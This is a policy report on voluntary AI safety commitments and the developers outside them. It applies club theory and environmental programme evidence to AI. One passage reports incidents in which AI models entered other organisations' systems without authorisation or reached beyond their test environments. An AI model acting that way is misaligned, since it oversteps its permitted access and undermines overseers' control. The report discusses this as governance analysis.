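# Safety commitments limited to leading AI labs, and their effect on open-weight and outside developers

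## The commitments, their signatories and the developers outside them

AI safety commitments are public promises by companies about how they will test, protect and release their models. Since 2023 the best-known promises have come from small groups of leading developers, mostly American, usually at government-convened meetings. Many other developers have made no such promises, and some of them publish capable models for anyone to download. Some people who follow the industry expect the promises of a few companies to become normal practice for the rest, while others expect risky activity to move to developers that did not sign.

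### Open-weight models, closed models and safety frameworks

An AI model is stored as a large file of numbers, called parameters or "weights", which the developer computes by training the model on data. Whoever holds the file can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the file on servers it controls and lets customers send requests through an app or a programming interface, so it can refuse a request, watch for abuse, ban an account or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, and nobody can recall the copies once people have downloaded them. Anyone can then run the model on their own machines and train it further, which can remove the developer's safeguards.

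*Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary by Ee and O'Brien for the research institute GovAI, describes the dispute over open release. Supporters argue that it makes developers more accountable and lets outsiders help find safety problems, while opponents worry about malicious use. There are also business incentives on both sides.

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on what levels of ability would make a model dangerous and what the company will do when a model reaches one. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives a typical example: if a model could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must make sure that consumers can't easily get that help from it, and must delay the model if the safeguards are not ready. Companies began publishing these policies in September 2023, according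 to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025.

A framework of this kind covers the company that wrote it, and a joint commitment covers the companies whose executives agreed to it. A developer that has accepted a given commitment is a signatory to it, and one that has not is an outside developer, whether its models are open or closed. Joint commitments apply only to the most advanced models, so a signatory can still have models that the commitment doesn't cover.

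### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made eight promises. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an archived copy of the White House fact sheet, lists them. The companies would test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and share what they learned about risks with one another and with governments. They would guard unreleased model weights against theft and make it easy for outsiders to report flaws. They would also develop ways to mark AI-generated content, report what their systems could and could not do, study risks to society, and build AI for problems such as cancer and climate change.

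The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the full text of the July commitments, limits the promises about particular models to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) notes that this excluded every model then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and Stability AI, joined in September 2023 under a different threshold. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), applies to any model more powerful than the best one the same company has produced. It therefore covered the next big model from a company some way behind the leaders, while the July wording would have left that company with nothing to test.

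The seven companies agreed to release model weights only when they intended to and had considered the security risks, but Ee and O'Brien pointed out that the companies offered no rule for deciding when to release them. Meta had published the weights of its Llama 2 model three days before the announcement. The companies also didn't tie release decisions to test results, so a signatory could find a problem in testing and publish the weights anyway without violating the commitments as written.

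The commitments set no penalty for companies that broke them. VentureBeat's *White House got AI firms to agree to voluntary safeguards* reported at the time that they were not enforceable and created no new regulation. The companies said only that they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024, had a much wider group of signatories. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists sixteen organisations. All seven of the original White House signatories signed again, six of them large American developers and the seventh Inflection. The other nine were IBM and xAI from the United States, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, G42 and the Technology Innovation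 Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and Zhipu.ai from China. METR counts four more companies that have joined since.

Each organisation agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and describe how the organisation would keep its models below them. In the strongest provision of any of the three commitments, the signatories agreed that "in the extreme" they would not develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold.

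The companies set the thresholds themselves, with input from "trusted actors" such as their home governments where appropriate. They may change their approach later if they explain the change publicly. As in 2023, there is no penalty for a breach. Four developers had agreed at the 2023 Bletchley summit to open their models to testing before release, but by the time Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* went to press, Politico had reported that three of them had not yet given the British government's institute that access. When the magazine asked the responsible department when it would push for mandatory commitments, the department answered that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

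The Seoul text defines "frontier AI" as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so the threshold rises as the best models improve. This matters a good deal for open-weight models. Suppose a closed model reaches some dangerous ability first, and its developer adds safeguards as promised. An open-weight model reaches the same ability a year later, when the best models are far ahead. The ability is still as dangerous, or nearly so, but the second model does not count as frontier AI. Its developer could be a signatory in good standing and have no obligations under the Seoul text for that release.

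### The White House Accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six executives signed the third commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose text is titled Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. "Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that several signatories had disclosed incidents involving AI models that summer. In four cases, Anthropic's Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and the incidents at Meta and OpenAI involved models reaching beyond their test environments.

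The signatories were Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. (The White House's later statements list SpaceX, another Musk company, in xAI's place.) Each company undertook to set up four layers of control, which Free Press Journal's *President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) quotes at length:

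1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team with the authority to make sure that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
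4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, and accepted that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time. Each Accord company must have an auditor, while the Seoul signatories only had to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". But the Accord is weaker than the Seoul commitments on limits, because none of its four layers includes a level of danger at which a company has to stop. The first layer also fits closed models far better than open ones, because a developer can monitor a deployed model when every request passes through its own servers, but not once people run the model elsewhere.

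Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch at which the other executives agreed on the text, but neither company signed. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) relays reports by Semafor and Politico that Zuckerberg came up with the idea and circulated the draft, and that Huang gathered support for it. Zuckerberg described the result as "an accord that the whole industry could come to", so he, at least, saw the six signatures as a beginning.

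The signed text had no penalties or timetable. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism. Duball also noted that Trump named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with bad actors, but not the Federal Trade Commission, which pursues companies for deceptive claims. The administration's tone hardened a little in October, when its AI task force told the labs that a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

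*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines set in December. By 31 December 2026, each of the six companies is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have held a meeting of the independent board committee. The pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet every deadline before anyone outside it had assessed any of its controls.

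### Who is outside

Outside developers have little in common except the missing signature, and it helps to separate four kinds.

Chinese open-weight labs, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, publish some of the most capable downloadable models. They joined neither White House commitment. Zhipu.ai's signature at Seoul shows that a Chinese lab will sometimes sign an international text, but not that one would join an American president's accord with American chief executives.

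Western open-weight labs include Mistral, which signed at Seoul but is outside the Accord, and research groups such as the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. Some small developers are outside the commitments because nobody invited them. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August that smaller labs were unhappy about rules for frontier models that the government was keeping private.

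Microsoft and Amazon are the large developers of closed models that did not sign the 2026 Accord. Both accepted the 2023 and 2024 commitments, so they still have commitments, though fewer than if they had signed.

Other developers modify released models. They include companies that adapt a model to their own business, hobbyists, and occasionally people who remove the safeguards and post the result for others. Many are individuals, some of them anonymous, and no government could convene them all. A commitment can affect them only through what the original developer decides to publish.

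Nearly every large signatory has published weights for at least one model, so signatories and open-weight developers overlap much more than the labels "open" and "closed" suggest.

| Developer | White House 2023 | Seoul 2024, first sixteen | Accord 2026 | An open-weight release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | yes | yes | yes | none |
| Google | yes | yes | yes | Gemma |
| Meta | yes | yes | yes | Llama |
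| OpenAI | yes | yes | yes | gpt-oss |
| Nvidia | yes (September) | no | yes | Nemotron |
| xAI | no | yes | yes | Grok-1 |
| Microsoft | yes | yes | no | Phi |
| Amazon | yes | yes | no | Chronos (forecasting) |
| Mistral AI | no | yes | no | Mixtral |
| Zhipu.ai | no | yes | no | GLM |
| DeepSeek | no | no | no | R1 |

Anthropic is the exception among the Accord's six, though it is not simply hostile to open weights. The programmer Simon Willison noted that it had not signed a public letter on open weights in July 2026. In a response published three days later, the company warned of cyberattacks and biological attacks but said it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". The European Union's code of practice and the American government's review of models before release each divide the industry differently.

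### Two hypotheses

The rising-standards hypothesis holds that a commitment by leading companies changes what other developers do. Customers and regulators come to expect an audit or a safety framework, and the leaders' published methods make it easier for others to supply one. If this is right, outside developers should start testing for dangerous abilities and publishing frameworks without having signed anything. The gap in safety practice between signatories and outsiders should shrink over the years because the outsiders improve. Signatories should also find their promises easier to keep as rivals take on similar burdens.

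According to the displaced-risk hypothesis, activity that signatories block continues elsewhere. For example, a fraudster banned by a closed developer might download an open-weight model. If the hypothesis is right, one would expect the forms of misuse that signatories block most strictly to appear on outside models before other forms do. One would also expect signatories to weaken their promises when they lose customers to less careful competitors, and to cite those competitors as the reason.

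Economists measure displacement with a leakage rate, which is the increase in a risky activity outside a code divided by the decrease the code caused among its signatories. If signatories' rules stop 100 fraud campaigns and 30 of them resume on outside models, the rate is 0.3 and the rules have prevented 70. If campaigns are equally harmful in both places, the commitment makes matters worse only when the rate is above 1. Because displacement can be partial, both hypotheses can be partly true at once. For example, an outside lab might copy the signatories' tests while its published weights attract users the signatories have banned.

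Simple counts of open-weight misuse or of outside developers' safety frameworks would show little about the commitments' effect. Open-weight models have become better and more popular for reasons unrelated to the commitments, and their misuse would probably have grown anyway. An outside developer that publishes a framework may just be obeying a law. Better evidence would link the change to the commitment, for example by showing that a signatory tightened a rule on a known date and that the same users turned up on another model soon afterwards. The hypotheses that commitments drive activity to other models and that outsiders copy them both assume that signing changed what the signatories did. If the signatories promised only what they already meant to do, their promises drove no activity out, and outsiders who copy them are following a practice that would have existed anyway.

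## How a voluntary club attracts members and holds them to its rules

A company that signs a safety commitment takes on burdens that its rivals avoid by not signing. No law required the companies at the White House or in Seoul to sign, so they presumably expected to gain something, or at least to lose little. Economists and political scientists have studied such bargains for decades as part of the theory of clubs. Their work helps explain which firms accept voluntary rules, which decline, and when a firm will sign and then ignore the rules.

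### From swimming pools to green clubs

The theory goes back to "An Economic Theory of Clubs", a 1965 article by the American economist James Buchanan. Economists of the time had good accounts of two extreme kinds of goods. At one extreme, if one person eats a loaf of bread, nobody else can, and the baker can refuse anyone who won't pay. At the other, national defence protects everybody, including people who paid nothing, so each person is tempted to free ride by letting the others pay. Buchanan wrote about the goods in between, such as swimming pools, which many people can share but whose owners can keep others out.

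Members of a swimming pool club have to decide how big the pool should be and how many people to admit. A bigger pool is nicer but costs more, and more members make each share of the bill smaller but crowd the water. As Essential Scholars (2023) explains in an introduction to Buchanan's ideas, the best choice of each depends on the other, so Buchanan solved for both together.

Buchanan also thought that whether people cooperate depends on how many people are involved. According to *James Buchanan*, Marciano's (2021) history of the idea, he believed that people in a small group adjust to one another and will often pay their share without a government forcing them. In a large group, each person takes everyone else's behaviour as given and doesn't pay, which Buchanan called "the large-number dilemma". The six companies that signed the 2026 Accord are a small group in this sense, while the world's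 AI developers, including all the hobbyists who modify downloaded models, are a very large one.

Two political scientists, Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash, applied the theory to voluntary environmental programmes, which they call "green clubs". Companies in these programmes agree to do more for the environment than the law requires. Unlike a pool club, whose members swim in the pool they pay for, a green club produces cleaner air that benefits everyone. *Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash 2013) describes the club's good name as the benefit that members keep to themselves. Only members may use the label, and one member's use of it takes nothing away from another's.

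The largest green club is ISO 14001, an international standard for how a facility manages its effects on the environment. By 2010, it had 250,000 participating facilities in 155 countries. The membership fee is a small part of what a facility pays to take part. Potoski and Prakash's *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005) put the cost of setting up the required management system and having it audited at between $25,000 and more than $100,000 per facility, plus a yearly cost to maintain it.

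If a firm adopts a club's practices alone and announces them, outsiders can't easily check what happens inside its factories, and the firm can quietly drop its promise. A club's rules are harder for any one member to change, and many firms advertise the same label. An AI company can likewise rewrite its own safety framework. The Seoul commitments fixed only part of this problem, because each signatory still sets its own thresholds.

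### When a firm joins

In symbols, a firm joins a club when

R + G + M > C + D

Every term is a yearly sum of money, and every term is the difference between being in the club and being out of it.

| Symbol | Meaning | What happens as the standard tightens |
|---|---|---|
| R | Reputation: goodwill from customers, investors and staff that only members get | Rises, but by less with each step |
| G | Lighter scrutiny from government | Rises if officials trust the stricter standard |
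| M | Other members-only benefits, such as shared safety information | Changes little |
| C | Cost of compliance, beyond what the firm would have done anyway | Rises, usually by more with each step |
| D | Profit on sales lost to non-members because of the rules | Near zero for rules that customers never notice, then steep |

An AI code might at first require only a published safety policy, which costs a few salaries and which customers don't notice. It might then require outside testing, which costs more and takes some weeks. If it next requires members to hold back a model until the safeguards work, a non-member may be selling something similar for months in the meantime. Each step probably improves a member's reputation, but the goodwill from the third is unlikely to make up for the lost sales. Each firm therefore has a standard beyond which it will not join, and because that standard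 differs between firms, a club that keeps tightening its rules tends to lose members a few at a time.

The terms are less clear-cut in practice than in the table. R may consist mostly of avoiding blame. Potoski and Prakash note that investors in a chemical company might not reward it for joining a programme but could still punish it for staying out, especially once its competitors have joined. G can exist without anyone promising it. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said that members of its 33/50 programme in the 1990s would get no special treatment, yet one study that Potoski and Prakash cite found that inspection rates fell by 6.6% for members and rose by 8% for non-members. D can be negative. American carmakers require many of their suppliers to hold ISO 14001 certificates, so a supplier loses sales by *not* joining. A sponsor can also make it expensive to stay out, as in proposals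 for climate clubs that would put tariffs on non-members.

C is zero for a firm that already does everything the club asks. Such a firm will join for the label without changing what it does, so even a strict club can fill up with these firms and look successful. ISO 14001 seems to have partly avoided this. Prakash and Potoski found in *The Voluntary Environmentalists* (2006) that it appealed most to firms with middling environmental records, and less to leaders or laggards. One likely reason is that leaders have other ways to show that they are clean, while laggards would have the most to fix.

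### Strictness and monitoring

A club's designer has to choose how strict the standard is and how closely to check that members keep it. Potoski and Prakash call the checking mechanisms "swords" and list outside audits, publication of the results, and sanctions. If the standard is too strict, R + G + M is less than C + D for most firms, and few join. If the checks are too weak, firms join, collect R and avoid C. When this shirking becomes common, outsiders stop believing the label and the honest members lose R too.

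Darnall, Ji and Potoski (2014), in *The Institutional Design of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, compared the rules of more than 400 programmes around the world and found large differences in quality. Some had strong standards, but weak monitoring allowed members to shirk them. Customers had trouble telling these programmes from the good ones, which hurts the good ones.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two choices interact. In an industry of ten firms, nine would join a lax safety code, and each would cut the risk it creates by 10 units. Only three would join a strict code, but each would cut its risk by 40 units.

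| | Members | Cut per member | Total cut | Total if a third of members shirk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax code | 9 | 10 | 90 | 60 |
| Strict code | 3 | 40 | 120 | 80 |

The strict code does better, even with seven of the ten firms outside it. It also stays ahead if a third of the members shirk under both codes. But shirking may not be equal, because a member of the strict code saves much more by cheating. If one of the strict code's three members shirks while all nine members of the lax code comply, the strict code totals 80 and the lax code 90. If the cheating becomes public and the label loses its value, the two honest members may also leave, which would reduce the strict code's total to zero.

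Adding up the cuts this way assumes that the risks from different firms are separate, as pollution from different chimneys mostly is. The risks are less separate if users one firm turns away can go to another, a problem called leakage.

Firms sometimes shirk without having planned to. A small firm may join because a big customer insists, then lack the staff to do what it promised. Training would help such a firm more than an audit would. Some clubs, such as the United Nations Global Compact, rely on professional norms. The Compact tries to teach companies good practice and has them learn from one another. Potoski and Prakash regard it as an open empirical question whether norms are enough.

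A club's sponsor can also cheat by quietly loosening the rules once the club has a good reputation, which it can keep benefiting from for some years. Or it can tighten the rules after members have spent money on joining and would find it costly to leave. Some clubs guard against this by making their rules hard to change. To change a standard, the International Organization for Standardization, which publishes ISO 14001, needs the votes of two-thirds of the members who worked on it and three-quarters of all voting members. The Sustainable Forestry Initiative, an American forestry programme, has a review board of 18 independent experts. Seoul signatories, by contrast, only have to explain a change publicly.

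### How big the club should be

The economists van 't Veld and Kotchen (2010), in a paper also titled *Green Clubs*, modeled mathematically how many members a club will get and how many it ought to have. Their model has identical firms, each making one unit of a product, and the same number of identical consumers, each buying one. A firm can make the product in the ordinary way or to a greener standard *s*, which costs an extra α*s*, where α is the cost of each one-unit increase in the standard. Consumers would pay a premium *f*(*s*) for the greener version, but they can't tell the two versions apart, so no firm would make it without a club to certify it.

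The club has to spend money on advertising the label and inspecting members. Each member's share of these costs, *k*(*n*), depends on the number of members *n*. It falls at first as more firms split the fixed costs, then rises as the club becomes unwieldy. Van 't Veld and Kotchen point out that they could instead have modeled crowding by having consumers pay less for a label that is no longer exclusive, and the results would be the same. That version fits AI better, because if every developer in the world had signed the Accord, a customer would learn nothing about any one of them from its signature.

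Firms keep joining as long as

*f*(*s*) > α*s* + *k*(*n*)

This is a simpler form of the joining condition, in which the price premium is the only benefit and members lose no sales to outsiders. If membership is open to all, firms join until the two sides of the condition are equal, at which point no member gains from belonging.

A voluntary club usually ends up the wrong size because firms and consumers ignore how their choices affect others. A firm deciding whether to join ignores the crowding it causes for existing members, which makes the club too big. Consumers ignore the good their purchase does for other people. Clean air, for example, reaches everyone, including those who bought the ordinary product, so consumers are willing to pay too little for the club's label, which makes the club too small. Crowding is the bigger problem when the public benefit is small, and free riding is the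 bigger problem when it is large. The stated aim of AI safety commitments is to prevent severe harm to people who are mostly not the signatories' customers, so free riding is probably the bigger problem there, and a club open to all would still be too small.

The club's size and standard then depend on the sponsor's aims. An industry association that can turn firms away will choose the size that gives the highest profit per member, which in the model is always smaller than the best size for society. An environmental group wants the largest total amount of green production, *n* × *s*, so it sets a stricter standard and admits firms until the profits are gone. A government would like to weigh everything, but if it can only announce a standard and invite firms to meet it, its best option is the same as the environmental group's. It could reach the best size for society with a subsidy for joining,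 or with an entry fee if crowding is the main problem.

A government may sometimes do better by letting the industry run the club and exempting it from competition law. Without the exemption, the club would have to admit everyone, so its members would earn nothing from it and nobody would found it. Van 't Veld and Kotchen find that this arrangement makes sense only when the public benefit is fairly small, which is a reason not to copy it for AI.

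The Seoul commitments resemble a government club, while the Accord is a hybrid of a government club and an industry club. Under the model, a club drafted by one of its members is likely to stay small. Mark Zuckerberg's hope that the whole industry would join may still be sincere. Potoski and Prakash observe that some industry clubs try to enrol every firm because an accident at one damages the reputation of the others. Their example is Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety programme. They note that large, profitable firms tend to start such clubs because they have the most to lose.

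The legal paper *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies this reasoning to frontier AI. A careless developer could bring down the entire industry, perhaps for a generation, while its competitors suffered most of the losses. Each developer is therefore tempted to take too little care, and the paper concludes that a legal mandate might even raise the industry's profits. Public trust in AI as a whole doesn't belong in R in the joining condition, because a developer benefits from it whether or not it signs. Existing members have good reason to want everyone in, but this shared trust gives an outsider little reason to join.

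### What it takes to keep members honest

Van 't Veld and Kotchen also work out when a member will cheat. Suppose that each year the club catches a cheating member with probability *q* and expels it for good. Expulsion may be the only punishment a voluntary club has, since a member can quit to avoid any other. Let *v* be the yearly net gain that an honest member gets from belonging, after all costs, and let C be the compliance cost that a cheat saves. The symbol δ stands for what a dollar of profit next year is worth to the firm today. Honesty pays when

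*v* ≥ C × (1 − δ)(1 − *q*) / *q*

A member that cheats gains C if the club doesn't catch it, and loses all its future gains from membership if the club does. The formula gives the smallest yearly gain from membership that makes cheating a bad gamble.

In another invented example, compliance costs $10 million a year and δ is 0.9. If the club catches half of all cheats each year, membership has to be worth at least $1 million a year to keep a firm from cheating. If it catches one in ten, membership has to be worth at least $9 million. If the firm is also in a race and cares much less about next year, so that δ is 0.5, that minimum rises to $45 million. An AI company that believes the next two years will decide the market may be in roughly that position, so a club of AI companies probably needs better monitoring than a club of paper mills.

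The three AI commitments carry no formal penalties, so they depend on journalists, researchers or governments noticing a broken promise, and on customers and staff caring enough to withdraw their goodwill. The Accord's auditors should make it more likely that someone notices a breach, but they report to the company's own board, and the company won't lose customers over a breach that its board keeps private.

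In the model, if customers hear about expulsions, firms stop joining once the club reaches the largest size at which complying is still more profitable than cheating, because they know that one more member would lead everyone to cheat and make the label worthless. Customers who never hear about expulsions lack this protection, so they will reasonably distrust any open club that doesn't catch every cheat. Van 't Veld and Kotchen conclude that both governments and industries gain from publicizing enforcement. But when customers are well informed, an industry club may choose to monitor imperfectly even if perfect monitoring costs nothing extra, because the threat of widespread cheating keeps new firms out and members' profits high.

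### When the government runs the club

Governments seem well placed to run clubs because only they can offer relief from regulation. In *Government Clubs*, Coglianese and Nash (2008) asked why the EPA's most generous programmes still had the fewest members, and compared three of them in detail.

| Programme | What a firm did to join | Main reward | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33/50 | Wrote a short letter promising to cut releases of at least one of 17 chemicals, by any amount | A certificate | About 1,300 |
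| Performance Track | Showed an independently assessed management system and a clean legal record, and filled in a 22-page application | Fewer routine inspections and reports | About 550 |
| Project XL | Negotiated an agreement with the EPA, state officials and local groups, taking 26 months on average | Waivers from particular regulations | About 50 |

The EPA did not check whether companies in 33/50 kept their promises, and up to 40% of them received the certificate even though the agency couldn't quantify their pledges. Members of Performance Track had to do much more for fairly little in return. The EPA estimated that two of the program's regulatory exemptions would save the average member about $1,350 a year. Project XL offered rewards large enough to matter to a big company. Intel, for example, avoided 30 to 50 permit reviews a year at a plant in Arizona. But companies spent about $350,000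 on the average proposal.

Coglianese and Nash attribute this pattern to the risk the agency takes. If the EPA excuses a company from inspections and that company then poisons a river, Congress and the newspapers will blame the EPA. Bigger rewards expose the agency to more blame, so it demands more of companies before admitting them. G does rise with the standard, but C rises too, often by more. Environmental groups did object more strongly as the rewards grew, and the agency's inspector general found that some members of Performance Track did worse than their industry's average.

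Coglianese and Nash then scored all 29 of the EPA's membership programmes for strictness of entry and size of reward. None of the six easiest programmes offered a large reward, while all three of the strictest did. The easy programmes also had more members on average, but this evidence is weak. One programme that taught schoolchildren about sun exposure had about 13,000 members, which raised the average, and Coglianese and Nash could not adjust for how many organisations might have wanted to join each programme. Their cleanest comparison is within a programme on indoor air in schools, which offered the same kind of applicant an easier award, with 54 members, and a harder one, with 44. This is consistent with easier entry attracting more members, but both the numbers and the difference between them are small.

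Government clubs, they conclude, can have many members or high standards but not both. The non-governmental ISO 14001 had roughly ten times as many American members as the EPA's Performance Track, although its requirements were similar and its rewards smaller. A government that offered AI signatories a lighter review of their new models would probably face the same difficulty as the EPA. Officials would design the entry requirements knowing that the first serious incident involving a lightly reviewed model would embarrass them for approving it.

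### What AI signatories can get that outsiders can't

The eight White House promises of 2023 and the four layers of the Accord are all things that companies will do, so anything the companies get in return has to come from elsewhere. Some possible rewards also go to outsiders. For instance, if the commitments persuade legislators that no law is necessary, DeepSeek avoids the law along with Google, so this benefit gives nobody a reason to sign.

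Information is easier to keep within a group. By 2023, Ee and O'Brien reported, the American government had briefed leading AI companies on cybersecurity because officials feared that China or others would try to steal their models. The signatories also promised to tell one another how malicious users get around safeguards. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, says labs could also test safety jointly and pool resources, but warns that fear of antitrust action may deter them even where cooperation would plainly help. That fear is understandable, because a few leading firms that share benefits and shut out smaller rivals look much like a cartel.

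Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) found in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* that industry groups had been key to making aviation and nuclear power safer. Unlike publishing model weights, however, running an airline or a nuclear plant requires a licence, which gives the owner a strong reason to stay on good terms with the rest of the industry and with the regulator.

Some of these benefits are worth much less to an open-weight developer than to a closed one. Briefings on theft are of little use for a model that anyone can download, though the developer may still want to protect its next model until release. News of the latest tricks for getting past safeguards helps with the version the developer hosts on its own servers, but does less for downloaded copies. But open-weight developers can't correct a mistake after publication, so a shared set of reliable tests for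 dangerous abilities should be worth more to them than to closed developers. It would also save small labs from building their own tests.

The reputational value of membership depends on who the developer's customers are. People who download free weights pay no premium for a safety label, but a company like Mistral, which also sells to businesses, could profit from one. Chinese labs have little use at home for an American president's approval, though foreign business customers might give them a reason to want it. ISO 14001 spread this way, with firms in exporting countries more likely to adopt it when it was common in the countries they sold to. A club has nothing to offer an anonymous hobbyist who strips the safeguards from a model, because that person has no reputation to protect.

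Smaller labs, already unhappy about the government's private rulebook, might care most about having a say. Joining the Accord would give them a seat at the signatories' regular meetings on standards, a benefit members can easily deny to others.

For an open-weight developer, the main drawback of joining may be that full compliance with the Accord's promise of monitoring could require it to stop publishing weights and lose the users who came for them. Few would accept that in exchange for test methods and a seat at a meeting. Some green clubs accommodate very different members by offering several levels of membership, as the LEED programme for buildings does with its certified, silver, gold and platinum ratings. An AI code could have a level that required thorough testing before release but no monitoring afterwards. This would be a much smaller burden for an open-weight developer, and it would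 cover the last point at which the developer still controls the model.

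## Whether members behave better than non-members

A code can attract many members and still change nothing if they do what they would have done anyway. Since the 1990s, researchers have tested whether environmental and safety programmes change their members' behaviour, with mixed results. Studies of AI commitments are newer and have much less data.

### Who joins

Comparing members with non-members proves little, because firms choose whether to join. If the firms that join are already clean, the programme gets credit for a difference it didn't cause. A dirty firm, on the other hand, may join to shield itself from criticism. Economists call this second problem adverse selection. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists it among the main obstacles to self-regulation, along with shirking and free riding.

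The comparison mixes two things:

gap between members and non-members = effect of joining + gap that would have existed anyway

Suppose that members average 20 chemical spills a year and non-members average 30. If members would have had 20 without the programme, it had no effect. If they joined because their records were very poor and would otherwise have had 40, the programme halved their spills, and the raw gap of ten shows only half of its effect. Researchers can't observe how many spills members would have had without the programme, so they have to estimate it, and their findings depend heavily on the method they use.

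### A programme with auditors

Potoski and Prakash carefully tested whether facilities certified under ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, behaved better than uncertified ones. They studied 3,709 American facilities that clean air law treats as major sources of pollution, of which 151, or about 4%, were certified by December 2001. They measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed a facility as out of compliance with air pollution rules, a serious label that usually follows a formal warning and several further steps.

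The study corrected for selection in two stages. The first estimated how likely each facility was to join, given its size, emissions, inspections, neighbourhood and state laws. Where possible it used figures from 1995 and 1996, because the standard came out in late 1996 and could hardly have affected them. The second stage estimated time out of compliance, controlling for the facility's earlier record and using a term from the first stage to represent unmeasured traits that made joining more likely.

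The method works best with a variable that affects whether a plant joins but has no direct effect on whether it complies. Potoski and Prakash used emissions, reasoning that clean air rules mostly prescribe equipment and paperwork and rarely limit the amount of pollution. A plant with more pollution to control might have more chances to break a rule, but they report that their result does not depend on using emissions.

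The study found that joining reduced the time a facility spent out of compliance by about 7 percentage points, or 25 days a year. The raw gap was much smaller: certified facilities were out of compliance 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%, a difference of about four days a year. Most of the effect therefore comes from the statistical adjustments. Part of the reason is that the model estimates that facilities that joined had unmeasured traits that made them more likely to break the rules, so it treats even a slightly better record than average as a larger improvement. That is plausible, since facilities with middling records were the most likely to join, but without the model the only evidence of an effect is the four-day difference.

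The result also held under other measures of compliance. It was a little weaker among facilities with perfect past records, which suggests that the standard helped most at facilities with problems to fix. Potoski and Prakash did not know which other voluntary programmes the facilities had joined, so those programmes may account for part of the result.

ISO 14001 requires a management system and a yearly audit but does not require a facility to break fewer laws. Potoski and Prakash think the system catches violations that come from ignorance and the audits discourage deliberate ones. The managers and regulators they interviewed often credited the audits, but the study had no unaudited members for comparison.

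### A programme without them

The American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme comes close to that missing experiment. The industry launched it in October 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and that the public blamed all firms, including the good ones. The industry's trade association made the programme a condition of membership.

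Responsible Care had more than 100 management practices, which told firms what to do but not how much to achieve. A firm had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but it decided by how much. King and Lenox point out that it could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each year the firm assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. The association had never expelled a member for falling short, and one of its board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The Seoul commitments have a similar design, since each AI company sets its own thresholds.

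King and Lenox tracked 3,606 chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996 using the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which American factories must report their emissions. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then worked out how much a facility of a given size and branch of the industry would normally emit. A facility was relatively dirty if it emitted more than that.

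The firms that joined were larger and better known than the rest, and they polluted more than similar firms. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members, and in the simpler models they improved more slowly. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with its own record in other years, this slower improvement was no longer statistically significant, in part because few firms joined or left after 1990. The evidence that the programme did no good is therefore stronger than the evidence that it did harm. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them appear to pollute more at the start.

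Over the same decade, the industry as a whole cut toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. Members could have announced large, real reductions and credited them to Responsible Care.

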